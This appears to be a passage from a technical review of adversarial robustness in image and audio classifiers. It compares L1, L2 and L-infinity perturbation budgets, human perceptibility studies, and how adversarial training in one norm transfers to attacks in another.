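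Classes of natural images also seem to overlap less than the Gaussian clouds. Dohmatob and Scetbon cite a finding by Yang and colleagues (2020) that images of different classes are well separated, so a sufficiently smooth classifier should not have to trade accuracy for robustness. The same reasoning applies to pairs of norms if the separation is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. With an L2 budget of 0.5, if two images of different classes are more than $1.74 + 0.5 = 2.24$ apart in L2, no L-infinity perturbation of one can coincide with an L2 perturbation of the other. Tramèr and Boneh's proof relies on such overlaps. The concentric spheres are also separated, and the boundary halfway between them did as well as possible in both norms. However, separation only shows that a suitable classifier exists, and training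 may not find it.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers whose boundaries can take any shape. They compare the boundary that is best under attack with the Bayes boundary, which makes the fewest errors on clean data. They prove that for an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ in any norm, the two differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is regular enough. The best L2 and L-infinity boundaries therefore both approach the Bayes boundary, and each other, as the budgets shrink. This suggests that the conflicts in linear models arise partly because the models are linear.

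Whether a boundary counts as regular depends on the norm. A circular boundary is regular for L2, and a square one is regular for L-infinity. Because a circular boundary is not regular for L-infinity, a problem with round classes has the weaker guarantee for L-infinity attackers.

The theorem is hard to apply to real images or recordings. Its constant can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so with thousands of coordinates the bound may exceed the whole range of the data at ordinary perturbation budgets. It also assumes that the data have positive probability density everywhere, which excludes classes separated by empty space, such as the concentric spheres. The version for finite training sets needs a number of examples that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3, which is far more than any image or audio dataset contains.

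The distance formula is probably the most useful of these results for real networks, because it only requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat close to the input. The weights $w$ are then the gradient of the score difference between the two classes, and the L2 distance to the boundary is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ times the L-infinity distance. This ratio ranges from 1, when the gradient is concentrated on one coordinate, to $\sqrt{d}$, when it is spread evenly. In a speaker-recognition system, the ratio depends on the feature extraction as well as the classifier, because the gradient with respect to the waveform passes through both.

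## How perturbation budgets in different norms are compared

Suppose a defence keeps 60% accuracy under an L-infinity attack and 40% under an L2 attack. The defence may be worse at resisting L2 perturbations, or the evaluator may have given the L2 attacker a larger budget. Distinguishing these explanations requires a method for deciding which L2 budget corresponds to a given L-infinity budget. Several methods exist, and for small colour images the L2 budgets they produce can differ by a factor of more than 50.

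### When one ball contains the other

The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. It allows any perturbation within a cube in 3,072 dimensions, whose corners are $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ from its centre. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 therefore contains the whole cube, and one of radius 0.031 lies inside it. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 falls between the two, so neither the ball nor the cube contains the other. An L2 attacker with this budget can change a single colour value by half its full range, 16 times as much as the L-infinity attacker can. But if the L2 attacker changes every value equally, each moves by only 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with 8 for the L-infinity attacker.

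If one ball contains the other, the attacker with the larger ball can use every perturbation available to the other attacker. Lower accuracy in the larger ball is therefore expected for any classifier and is not evidence about the effect of the norm. Higher accuracy there would mean that the attack on the larger ball had failed to find some adversarial examples. Some audio experiments use an L-infinity budget of 0.002 and an L2 budget of 0.253. For one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, this L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball.

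Göpfert and colleagues point out that robustness in L-infinity always implies robustness in L2 at the same numerical budget. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, robustness at the usual L-infinity budget guarantees L2 robustness only up to a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

When neither ball contains the other, a classifier can be more accurate under either norm. But its worst-case L2 accuracy is at least as high as its L-infinity accuracy when the L2 radius is 0.031, and no higher when the L2 radius is 1.74. An evaluator can therefore usually make L2 look easier or harder than L-infinity by choosing an L2 radius in that range. A claim that a defence "does worse under L2" needs to include both budgets, and preferably accuracy at several L2 budgets.

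### The same numbers at a higher resolution

The corner distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so a pair of budgets that seems reasonable for small images can be very unequal for large ones. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a system that looks for defects in photographs of industrial products by comparing them with a few defect-free examples. Their defence shifts the image by a few random pixels and uses a small network to clean up its features. They measured AUROC, the probability that the system gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. With four reference images, the defended system scored as follows against 20-step PGD:

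| Dataset | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 73.3% |

Khan and Krawczyk's L2 budget of 0.25 allows a much smaller overall change than their L-infinity budget, although the number is eight times larger. The images are 448 pixels square and have 602,112 colour values, so the corners of the L-infinity cube are 24.3 from its centre, or 97 times the L2 radius. An L2 attacker who spread the budget evenly would change each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Keeping the customary CIFAR-10 ratio of L2 radius to corner distance would have required an L2 budget of 7, which is 28 times the one they used.

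Khan and Krawczyk attribute the gap to the strength of the threat model and explicitly do not claim any special robustness to L2. That seems right, but their explanation is less convincing. They write that the L2 constraint spreads the perturbation across all pixels, but it would let the attacker put the whole perturbation into one colour value and change it by 64 steps. Their attack may have spread its perturbation anyway, because their general formula for PGD uses sign steps in every norm. The standard L2 version follows the gradient itself and would probably have been more effective. Even so, the small budget is the simplest explanation for the high scores.

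### Volume and energy

Araujo and colleagues compared L-infinity and L2 balls of equal volume. On CIFAR-10, the L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of 0.84. Equal volume gives both attackers the same quantity of possible perturbations, but an attacker needs only one that works. Volume is also so sensitive to radius in high dimensions that making the L2 ball's radius 1% larger multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, although this would hardly change a classifier's accuracy. Equal volume is therefore a poor basis for saying that two attackers are equally strong, though it is reasonable for describing how much two balls overlap.

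A more practical approach is to measure the L2 norm of the perturbations that an L-infinity attack produces and use it as the L2 budget. This budget depends on the attack, because FGSM changes all or nearly all pixels by the full L-infinity limit, while PGD leaves many pixels well short of it.

In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) measured the L2 norms of attacks on ImageNet photographs, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The root-mean-square change per colour value, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, was about 7 for PGD, about 12 for two variants of PGD that build up momentum from step to step, and close to the maximum of 16 for FGSM. The L2 norms of the momentum variants and FGSM were thus 70% to 130% larger than PGD's. The gap between FGSM and PGD is about 7 dB.

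The difference matters in transfer attacks, where an attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Chen, Tao and colleagues ran seven optimisation methods on four source models and tested the resulting examples on nine other models. They stopped each attack once the source model's loss reached a set level, so that no method raised it further than the others. The methods that produced larger L2 norms generally transferred better. Adding a term that rewarded a larger L2 norm improved transfer for every method, and when all the methods had a root-mean-square change of 15, nearly all transferred about equally well. That last result is a little less striking than it looks, because 15 is so close to the limit of 16 that at most 12% of the colour values can have stayed unchanged. The methods could vary little except the direction of each change. Still, the experiment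 with the added term shows that L2 size affects transfer even when the L-infinity budget is fixed.

If PGD uses its budget on CIFAR-10 about as fully as it did on ImageNet, the L2 budgets that correspond to 8/255 are:

| How the budgets are matched | L2 budget |
|---|---|
| Largest sphere inside the cube | 0.031 |
| L2 norm of a typical PGD perturbation | 0.76 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 |
| L2 norm of a random point in the cube | 1.00 |
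| L2 norm of a typical momentum-PGD perturbation | 1.30 |
| Smallest sphere containing the cube | 1.74 |

The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is smaller than every entry except the first, so by most of these standards the L2 benchmark is a milder test than the L-infinity one.

Comparing budgets at equal energy is also biased, in favour of the L2 attacker. If the L2 budget equals the L2 norm of a successful L-infinity perturbation, the L2 attacker can reuse that perturbation or look for a better one. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, the gain ranges from nothing, if all the weights have the same magnitude, to a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, if only one weight is nonzero.

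When both attackers know the defence and attack it well, accuracy should be somewhat lower under L2 than under L-infinity at equal energy. Higher accuracy under L2 would be more surprising and would suggest that the L2 attack was weak. In a non-adaptive test, it could also mean that the defence happens to remove that attack's perturbations more easily. In audio, matching energy on the same recording means matching the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the attacks in the 2022 speaker-recognition study differ in SNR as well as in norm.

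### What people see

Perturbations are usually kept small to keep people from noticing them, so one could also match budgets by how noticeable the perturbations are. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Six US election-security experts looked at physical examples of perturbed images and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. Their votes led to budgets of 16/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1. These budgets are not necessarily equivalent, because one may be just under the threshold of visibility and another far below it.

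Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to increase a perturbation one step at a time, stopping when the image looked just noticeably different. The study used ten kinds of perturbation, including those produced by FGSM and PGD. If a norm matched human vision, people would stop at about the same value of that norm for every kind of perturbation of a given photograph.

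Participants did not notice different kinds of perturbation at the same norm size. On the macaw, the median stopping point had an L2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale for PGD noise and about 4,402 for an equal shift of every colour value towards mid-grey. On the cat, participants noticed a change to a small rectangle at an L-infinity size of 35 and to a large rectangle at 12. They noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered over the cat photograph, but at 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes. No Lp norm can explain this last difference, because changing the same number of values by the same amount gives the same norm wherever the values are.

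Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the threshold at which participants noticed a change varied least in the L3 norm, though it still varied a lot. Participants could flip back to the original image, which probably made them more sensitive than people who see only the altered image. Because the study used three photographs, it gives better evidence against a universal conversion between norms than for any new one.

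Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued against using Lp norms to measure perceptual similarity in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. According to Sen and colleagues, that earlier paper found that people may assign two perturbed thumbnails to different categories even when both are equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L-infinity.

Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can also look quite different. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to choose half the images, these rates show which attacks are more visible but don't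 measure how often people would notice them unprompted.

The usual budget of 8/255 may be visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which participants noticed perturbations more often as the budget increased, and suggests that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. The macaw result also supports this, since an L2 norm of 1,049 on an image of that size is a root-mean-square change of only 2 steps.

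Some researchers instead use LPIPS, a learned distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. For *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), crowdworkers judged whether pairs of images were the same or different, and LPIPS tracked their answers better than the L2 norm did, even with an untrained network. The L-infinity budget is also a poor guide to LPIPS distance. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks limited to 8/255 and finds that one has 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other, which it attributes to one attack changing 99.3% of the pixels and the other 61.3%. Network features don't always give a better measure, though. Sen and colleagues found that distances in a network's last hidden layer fitted their data worse than the L3 norm.

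### What people hear

Two pure tones of the same amplitude and length have practically the same L-infinity norm, L2 norm and SNR when added to a voice recording. Yet a listener may completely miss a tone close in frequency to the loudest part of the voice and clearly hear one in a band where the recording is silent. This is due to psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound raises the level that a quieter sound at a nearby frequency must reach before people can hear it.

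*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes how to calculate the masking threshold, the level at each frequency below which sounds are effectively inaudible. The attacker cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, computes the spectrum of each and finds the peaks that are audible and stronger than anything close by in frequency. Each peak raises the threshold at the frequencies around it, with less effect further from the peak. The attacker adds these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence to get the masking threshold. The attacker can then penalise only the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold, as in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), instead of limiting the waveform's norm.

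*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) reports a listening test with headphones in a soundproofed chamber, using nine clips of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners heard a clear difference between perturbations that took account of hearing thresholds and those that did not, but they still usually rated the original recording higher than either perturbed version.

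How poorly the norms match perceived similarity depends on the kinds of sound compared. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), 30 students rated the similarity of original and altered speech on a scale from 1 to 7. The 90 altered clips contained ordinary noise, environmental sounds such as wind or traffic, or changes based on shifted pitch and rhythm. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the ratings. For a good measure, this correlation should be close to −1 if it is a norm, since larger perturbations should sound less similar, and close to 1 if it is SNR, which falls as perturbations grow.

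| Type of change | L2 | L-infinity | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.93 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Environmental sounds | −0.28 | −0.48 | 0.42 |
| Pitch and rhythm | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| All clips | −0.37 | −0.46 | 0.13 |

Both norms work well for comparing noise perturbations with each other, but poorly for comparing different types of change. However, the noise was Gaussian, and adversarial noise has more structure, so the high correlations may not carry over fully to PGD or CW2 attacks.

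*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak overall relation in music. Two hundred volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of clips, and SNR had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with their ratings. But the alterations included changes of speed and pitch, which can make waveforms very different even when the clips still sound alike. This correlation is therefore more relevant to comparing noise with a pitch shift than to comparing L-infinity noise with L2 noise.

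In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) come closer to that comparison by asking people to judge actual attacks on speaker identification. They kept answers from 119 of 150 online participants, who labelled each clip normal or abnormal or said they were unsure. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, participants called 76% of the clips from one attack abnormal and 62% of those from another, compared with 30% of randomly chosen unaltered clips. Travers and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify that a perturbation is imperceptible in general, because audibility depends on the listener's training and hearing, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. Budgets matched by audibility are therefore matched only for particular listeners and conditions.

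Speech researchers often use an automatic score called PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) in place of listeners. *FoolHD* (2020), for example, uses PESQ to assess how imperceptible its attack on speaker identification is. In 2001, the International Telecommunication Union adopted PESQ as a standard for testing telephone speech. The software aligns the original and altered recordings in time and volume, estimates how loud each would sound in different frequency bands, and converts the differences into a predicted quality rating. Raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, and higher is better. Because PESQ works with perceived loudness, it can account for some of the masking effects that SNR ignores.

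PESQ was designed for speech codecs and faulty phone connections, so its accuracy there may not carry over to adversarial noise. It also estimates quality rather than whether a listener would notice a change, and a listener can hear a faint hiss and still rate the speech as good. Because it gives one score for the whole recording, a short but obvious click may have little effect. Such tools can also be accurate for one type of distortion but not overall. In the study with 30 students, NISQA, a newer speech-quality score based on a neural network, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.84 for noise but only 0.14 across all the clips.

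## Image classifiers trained against one norm and attacked in another

Adversarial training requires a choice of norm, and for images developers have usually chosen L-infinity. Theorems about simple models don't show how well such a network will resist L2 attacks, because robustness in one norm conflicts with robustness in the other in only some of those models. Researchers have therefore trained networks against one norm and attacked them in another. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the standard attacks at first gave incorrect results. On colour photographs, how well the networks resist L2 attacks depends heavily on the size of the perturbation allowed.

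### Early results on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against L-infinity perturbations. They had found that PGD reaches about the same loss from almost any starting point, so they reasoned that a network that resists PGD should resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". This argument applies only to attacks within the same set of allowed perturbations, in their case an L-infinity ball, so it does not cover L2 perturbations outside that ball.

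However, there also seemed to be direct evidence that L-infinity training protects against L2 attacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, note that both Mądry's group and the designers of TRADES had reported such protection. (TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises a network for treating the clean and perturbed versions of an image differently.) Li and colleagues' first test on MNIST gave a similar result. An L-infinity-trained network scored 92.5% under L-infinity PGD with a budget of 0.3 and 92.8% under L2 PGD with a budget of 4.0, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

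They then tried an attack designed for regions where the loss is nearly flat. At each step, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the current image, computes the gradient at each copy and moves the image along the average gradient. Under this attack, with the same L2 budget, the network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 0%, and a TRADES network's fell from 91.7% to 3.2%. A network trained against L2 attacks kept 96.6% accuracy, but plain L-infinity PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.4%.

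People can see the changes at an L2 budget of 4.0, although the digits stay readable. At a budget of 2.0, accuracy under the new attack was 41%.

Li and colleagues call this a second-order attack. Where the gradient is zero, the change in the loss depends on its curvature:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The best direction is then the leading eigenvector of $H$. The gradient at a slightly displaced point $x + u$ is about $Hu$, which tends to lean towards that eigenvector. This reasoning supports using one noisy gradient, but not the average of many, because positive and negative displacements are equally likely and their contributions $Hu$ cancel out. What remains is the gradient of a blurred version of the loss. Blurring could help for a different reason, which is that it gives a slope to a function that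 is flat and then jumps.

### How thresholds mask the gradient

The loss of an L-infinity-trained MNIST network does have this shape, and Tramèr and Boneh found out why by inspecting the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters had very small weights. The three exceptions each had a single large weight and acted as thresholds, computing either

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.3)) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.7))$$

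for a pixel value $x$ and some positive constant $\alpha$. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1 (ink). An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a background pixel to 0.3 at most and lower an ink pixel to 0.7 at most, so the attack cannot switch these filters on or off.

An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise about 44 of the 784 pixels from 0 to 0.3, or fewer pixels to higher values. But PGD has no gradient to guide its choice of pixels, because the threshold filters output zero and have zero gradient until a background pixel passes 0.3. The loss stays flat, then jumps once enough pixels cross the threshold.

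Tramèr and Boneh therefore also used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 test images with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 2. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every L2 attack they tried.

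| Training | L-infinity PGD | L2 PGD | L2 Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Against L-infinity | 91.1% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Against L2 | 0.4% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

The L-infinity-trained network was less than three points better than an undefended one under L2. But L2 PGD alone, even with 100 steps and 40 restarts, makes it look more robust to L2 attacks than the network trained against them. CW2 was no more effective an attack and left 78.4% accuracy. With an L1 budget of 10, the L-infinity-trained network scored 12.1% and the undefended one 12.4%.

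In the other two rows the Boundary Attack does worse than PGD, as is normal for a gradient-free attack. Its much greater success in the middle row is a sign of masked gradients. Schott and colleagues had already attacked the MNIST network of Mądry's group with gradient-free methods in several norms, and concluded in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that the dataset was far from solved.

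Li and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that adversarial training can reduce the training loss by making the worst point in the ball hard to find, when it is meant to make the network correct there. They measured much smaller gradients in a TRADES network than in an ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients alone don't explain why PGD still works well against these networks in L-infinity. The thresholds do explain it, because an L-infinity attacker stays in a region where the loss is smooth, while a successful L2 attacker has to cross a jump.

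Training against L2 attacks could also have led the network to learn thresholds. Tramèr and Boneh point out that thresholds would have given it a lower training loss, since L2 PGD does worse against them. The network instead learned a different solution that also withstood the Boundary Attack.

Li and colleagues found a partial remedy in ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples from other networks. An MNIST network trained this way against L-infinity scored 65.3% under L2 PGD and 65.8% under their own attack, again with a budget of 4.0. They take the similar scores as evidence that the network's gradients are no longer misleading. But they did not run the Boundary Attack or any other gradient-free method, so the network's true accuracy under L2 attack may be lower than 65%.

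This kind of masking seems to be much less of a problem for colour photographs. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. Photographs have pixel values throughout the range, so a threshold at a fixed brightness would offer little protection. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, and it scored 71.0% under L-infinity attack but only 16.4% under L1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8. Gradient attacks were more effective than a gradient-free L1 attack, which on its own left accuracy at 52.7%. A network trained against L1 perturbations did better across norms, scoring 66.2% under L1 attack and 53.4% under L-infinity attack.

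### How training changes the perturbations

Araujo and colleagues measured what happens to the attacker's perturbations on CIFAR-10 when a network has had adversarial training in the other norm. They gave PGD an L-infinity budget of 0.031 or an L2 budget of 0.83, so that the two balls had about the same volume. These are the average sizes of the resulting perturbations:

| Attack | Network | Average L2 norm | Average L-infinity norm |
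|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | Undefended | 0.830 | 0.075 |
| L2 PGD | Trained against L-infinity | 0.830 | 0.200 |
| L-infinity PGD | Undefended | 1.400 | 0.031 |
| L-infinity PGD | Trained against L2 | 1.640 | 0.031 |

(The paper's caption mentions only L-infinity training, but the last row is for an L2-trained network.)

PGD normally goes to the edge of its ball whether or not it fools the network, so the L2 attacks have an L2 norm of 0.83 because that is the ball's radius. The unchanged figures are therefore uninformative, and the table is not evidence that either network is vulnerable.

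The table does show that L-infinity training changed the shape of L2 perturbations. The largest change to any colour value rose from 0.075 to 0.2, more than six times the L-infinity budget. An L2 perturbation of the undefended network had roughly the same energy as 122 colour values each changed by that perturbation's largest amount, and training reduced this number to only 17. Each L2 PGD step is proportional to the gradient, so the trained network's gradient is probably concentrated on fewer colour values. The distance formula for linear classifiers predicts this, since a classifier gains L-infinity robustness by reducing the sum of its absolute weights relative to its margin.

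L-infinity attacks became more evenly spread after L2 training. Their L2 norm rose from 1.40 on the undefended network to 1.64, close to the 1.72 they would have if every colour value changed by 0.031. The 1.40 is also much higher than the 0.76 one would expect from PGD's behaviour on ImageNet, so an L2 budget matched to PGD's energy on CIFAR-10 may need to be nearly twice that estimate.

Araujo and colleagues also ran CW2. After L-infinity training, most of its adversarial examples lay outside the L-infinity ball but at about the same L2 distance as before. The paper concludes that the L2 robustness of such a network is almost null. Its own accuracy figures, from 20-step PGD with the same two budgets, contradict this:

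| Training | Clean | L-infinity PGD | L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Against L-infinity | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| Against L2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |

L-infinity training gave some protection against L2 attacks, though less than L2 training did. Under a PGD attack limited to an L2 distance of 0.83, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 37% after L-infinity training and 52% after L2 training.

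Transfer in the other direction is even better, with the L2-trained network scoring only six points lower under L-infinity PGD than the network trained for that norm. On MNIST, L2 training had given almost no protection against L-infinity attacks. A likely reason for the difference is that MNIST's L-infinity budget of 0.3 is about ten times as large as CIFAR-10's. A network can withstand changes that large on black-and-white digits by using thresholds, which the L2-trained MNIST network had not learned. The relative size of the budgets doesn't explain the difference, because both here and in Li and colleagues' experiment the L2 budget was 48% of the distance from the centre of the L-infinity cube to a corner.

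### A grid of training and attack types

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) varied the budgets as well as the norms. They used five types of perturbation: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic and JPEG. The elastic attack shifts parts of the image slightly sideways, and the JPEG attack limits how much it changes the numbers that JPEG compression computes from the image. Each type had six or seven budgets, which made 32 attacks in all. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a common design for image classification, on 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution. They trained networks against every type at a range of budgets, then ran every attack against every network.

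They chose the budget ranges so that no attack type would look stronger just because its budgets were larger. At the bottom of each range, training against the attack should barely reduce clean accuracy. At the top, the attack should either cause many errors even in networks trained against it or change the images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately picked a lopsided subset of budgets, the L1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than they did in the full grid.

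Kang and colleagues compared networks trained at L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with networks trained at L-infinity budgets from 1 to 16, both on the 0–255 scale. At every budget for which L-infinity training helped at all, the L2-trained networks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks and better against all other types. Against the stronger half of the attacks, the network trained with the largest L2 budget roughly matched or beat the best L-infinity-trained network for each attack. Kang and colleagues call this "some evidence" that L2 is the more effective norm to train against.

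The L2 budgets in this comparison were large, though. Each was 300 times the corresponding L-infinity budget. For images of this size, the distance to a corner of the L-infinity cube is 388 times the L-infinity budget, so the L2 radius was 77% of the corner distance, compared with 29% for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. L2 training therefore used perturbations with about as much energy as an L-infinity attack produces, which may be why the networks lost so little accuracy against L-infinity attacks. The grid does not show that L2 training with a smaller budget would do as well.

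Training against one type of perturbation can also lower accuracy against others. Kang and colleagues found that training against elastic attacks with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types. They could see this only because they had tested several budgets of each type.

Each attack in this study aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. That is harder than causing any error at all, so these networks would probably do worse under the untargeted attacks that most of the CIFAR-10 experiments used.

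### Thirty defences in four norms

Scionis and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison, testing 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences in the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. For each norm, they combined attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They drew on seven such attacks, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes, and each combination uses up to 12,000 passes through the network. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each of 1,000 images and used these sizes to plot each model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget.

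Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under these curves so that they can rank the models without choosing a budget. They imagine a defence that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real model for that image. A model's score is its area as a percentage of the imaginary defence's area.

Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity that ranked first under that norm but 16th under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0. Its score fell from 87.7 under L-infinity to 54.2 under L2 and 25.5 under L1. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained against L1 came first under L1, third under both L0 and L2, and 16th under L-infinity.

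The following table groups the single-norm CIFAR-10 models by training norm and gives their average robust accuracy at the standard budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. The averages exclude one L-infinity defence that scored 0% in all three norms.

| Trained against | L1 attacks | L2 attacks | L-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (11 models) | 9.6% | 64.8% | 60.7% |
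| L2 (4 models) | 33.6% | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| L1 (1 model) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled experiment, because both models are from Rade and colleagues and use the same small ResNet architecture. The model trained against L2 scored 13 points lower than the one trained against L-infinity under L-infinity attack, but 12 points higher under L2 and 39 points higher under L1. The group averages, which include these two models, show a similar pattern, though the other models differ in more than the training norm. Two further models, trained against L0, ranked first and fourth under L0 attack but scored 0% under L-infinity and at most 7.4% under L2.

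The L-infinity-trained models were more accurate under L2 attacks than under the L-infinity attacks they were trained to resist. This reflects the budgets more than the norms, since an L2 budget of 0.5 is mild next to an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The order reversed on ImageNet, where all ten models were L-infinity-trained and averaged 43% accuracy under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 but only 14% under L2 attacks with a budget of 3.0. That L2 budget is 49% of the distance from the centre of the L-infinity cube to a corner, compared with 29% on CIFAR-10. The larger relative budget is an obvious reason for the drop, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

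The choice of budget also affects the ranks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the L1-trained model was 14th on CIFAR-10, half a point behind the model that led under L-infinity. It ranks third under L2 because its accuracy falls more slowly at larger budgets. The scores count every budget equally, up to the point where even the imaginary defence fails on all images, so they partly measure robustness to very large perturbations. Someone who cares only about small L2 perturbations would have little reason to prefer the L1-trained model.

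The penalty for L2 training under L-infinity attack also seems to shrink as the L2 training budget grows. It was 13 points for the ResNet-18 pair, assuming that Rade and colleagues trained at the standard L2 budget, which is 29% of the corner distance. It was six points in Araujo and colleagues' experiments at 48%, and slight in Kang and colleagues' at 77%. These experiments used different networks and attacks, so the trend is only suggestive. But it would make sense if L2-trained networks do badly under L-infinity attack partly because they were trained on smaller perturbations.

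A strong model can also do well in several norms without being trained against all of them. Three ImageNet models by Singh and colleagues ranked in the top five in all four norms, although all ten models compared were trained against L-infinity alone. The three kept at least 27% accuracy under L2 attack, one of them 31%, while five of the other seven scored below 5%. Architecture and training procedure evidently matter as well as the norm.

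All the attacks in this comparison use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not accurately measure defences that mask their gradients, so the measured accuracy of any such model could be too high.

### Ten public models and the best current accuracies

In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) ran a simpler test on ten L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The L-infinity attacks were FGSM, PGD with 100 steps and AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. The L2 attacks were Carlini-Wagner (CW2) and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The only L1 attack was EAD, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that favours changing few pixels. The budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 in L-infinity, from 0.1 to 2.0 in L2 and from 1 to 10 in L1.

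Compared with L-infinity accuracy, accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over the norms and 23.5 points lower in each model's worst norm. L1 was the worst norm for the models whose results Talluri breaks down. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but that gap is 11.2 points. The figures are hard to interpret because Talluri does not explain how results at different perturbation budgets were used to calculate them.

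The loss at standard budgets is probably larger than 23.5 points. In Scionis and colleagues' test, the accuracy of L-infinity-trained models averaged 51 points lower under L1 attacks than under L-infinity attacks. That test used a larger L1 budget than any of Talluri's, and several attacks instead of one. Talluri's worst case is also the lowest accuracy in any single norm. Union accuracy would be lower if different attacks fooled the models on different images.

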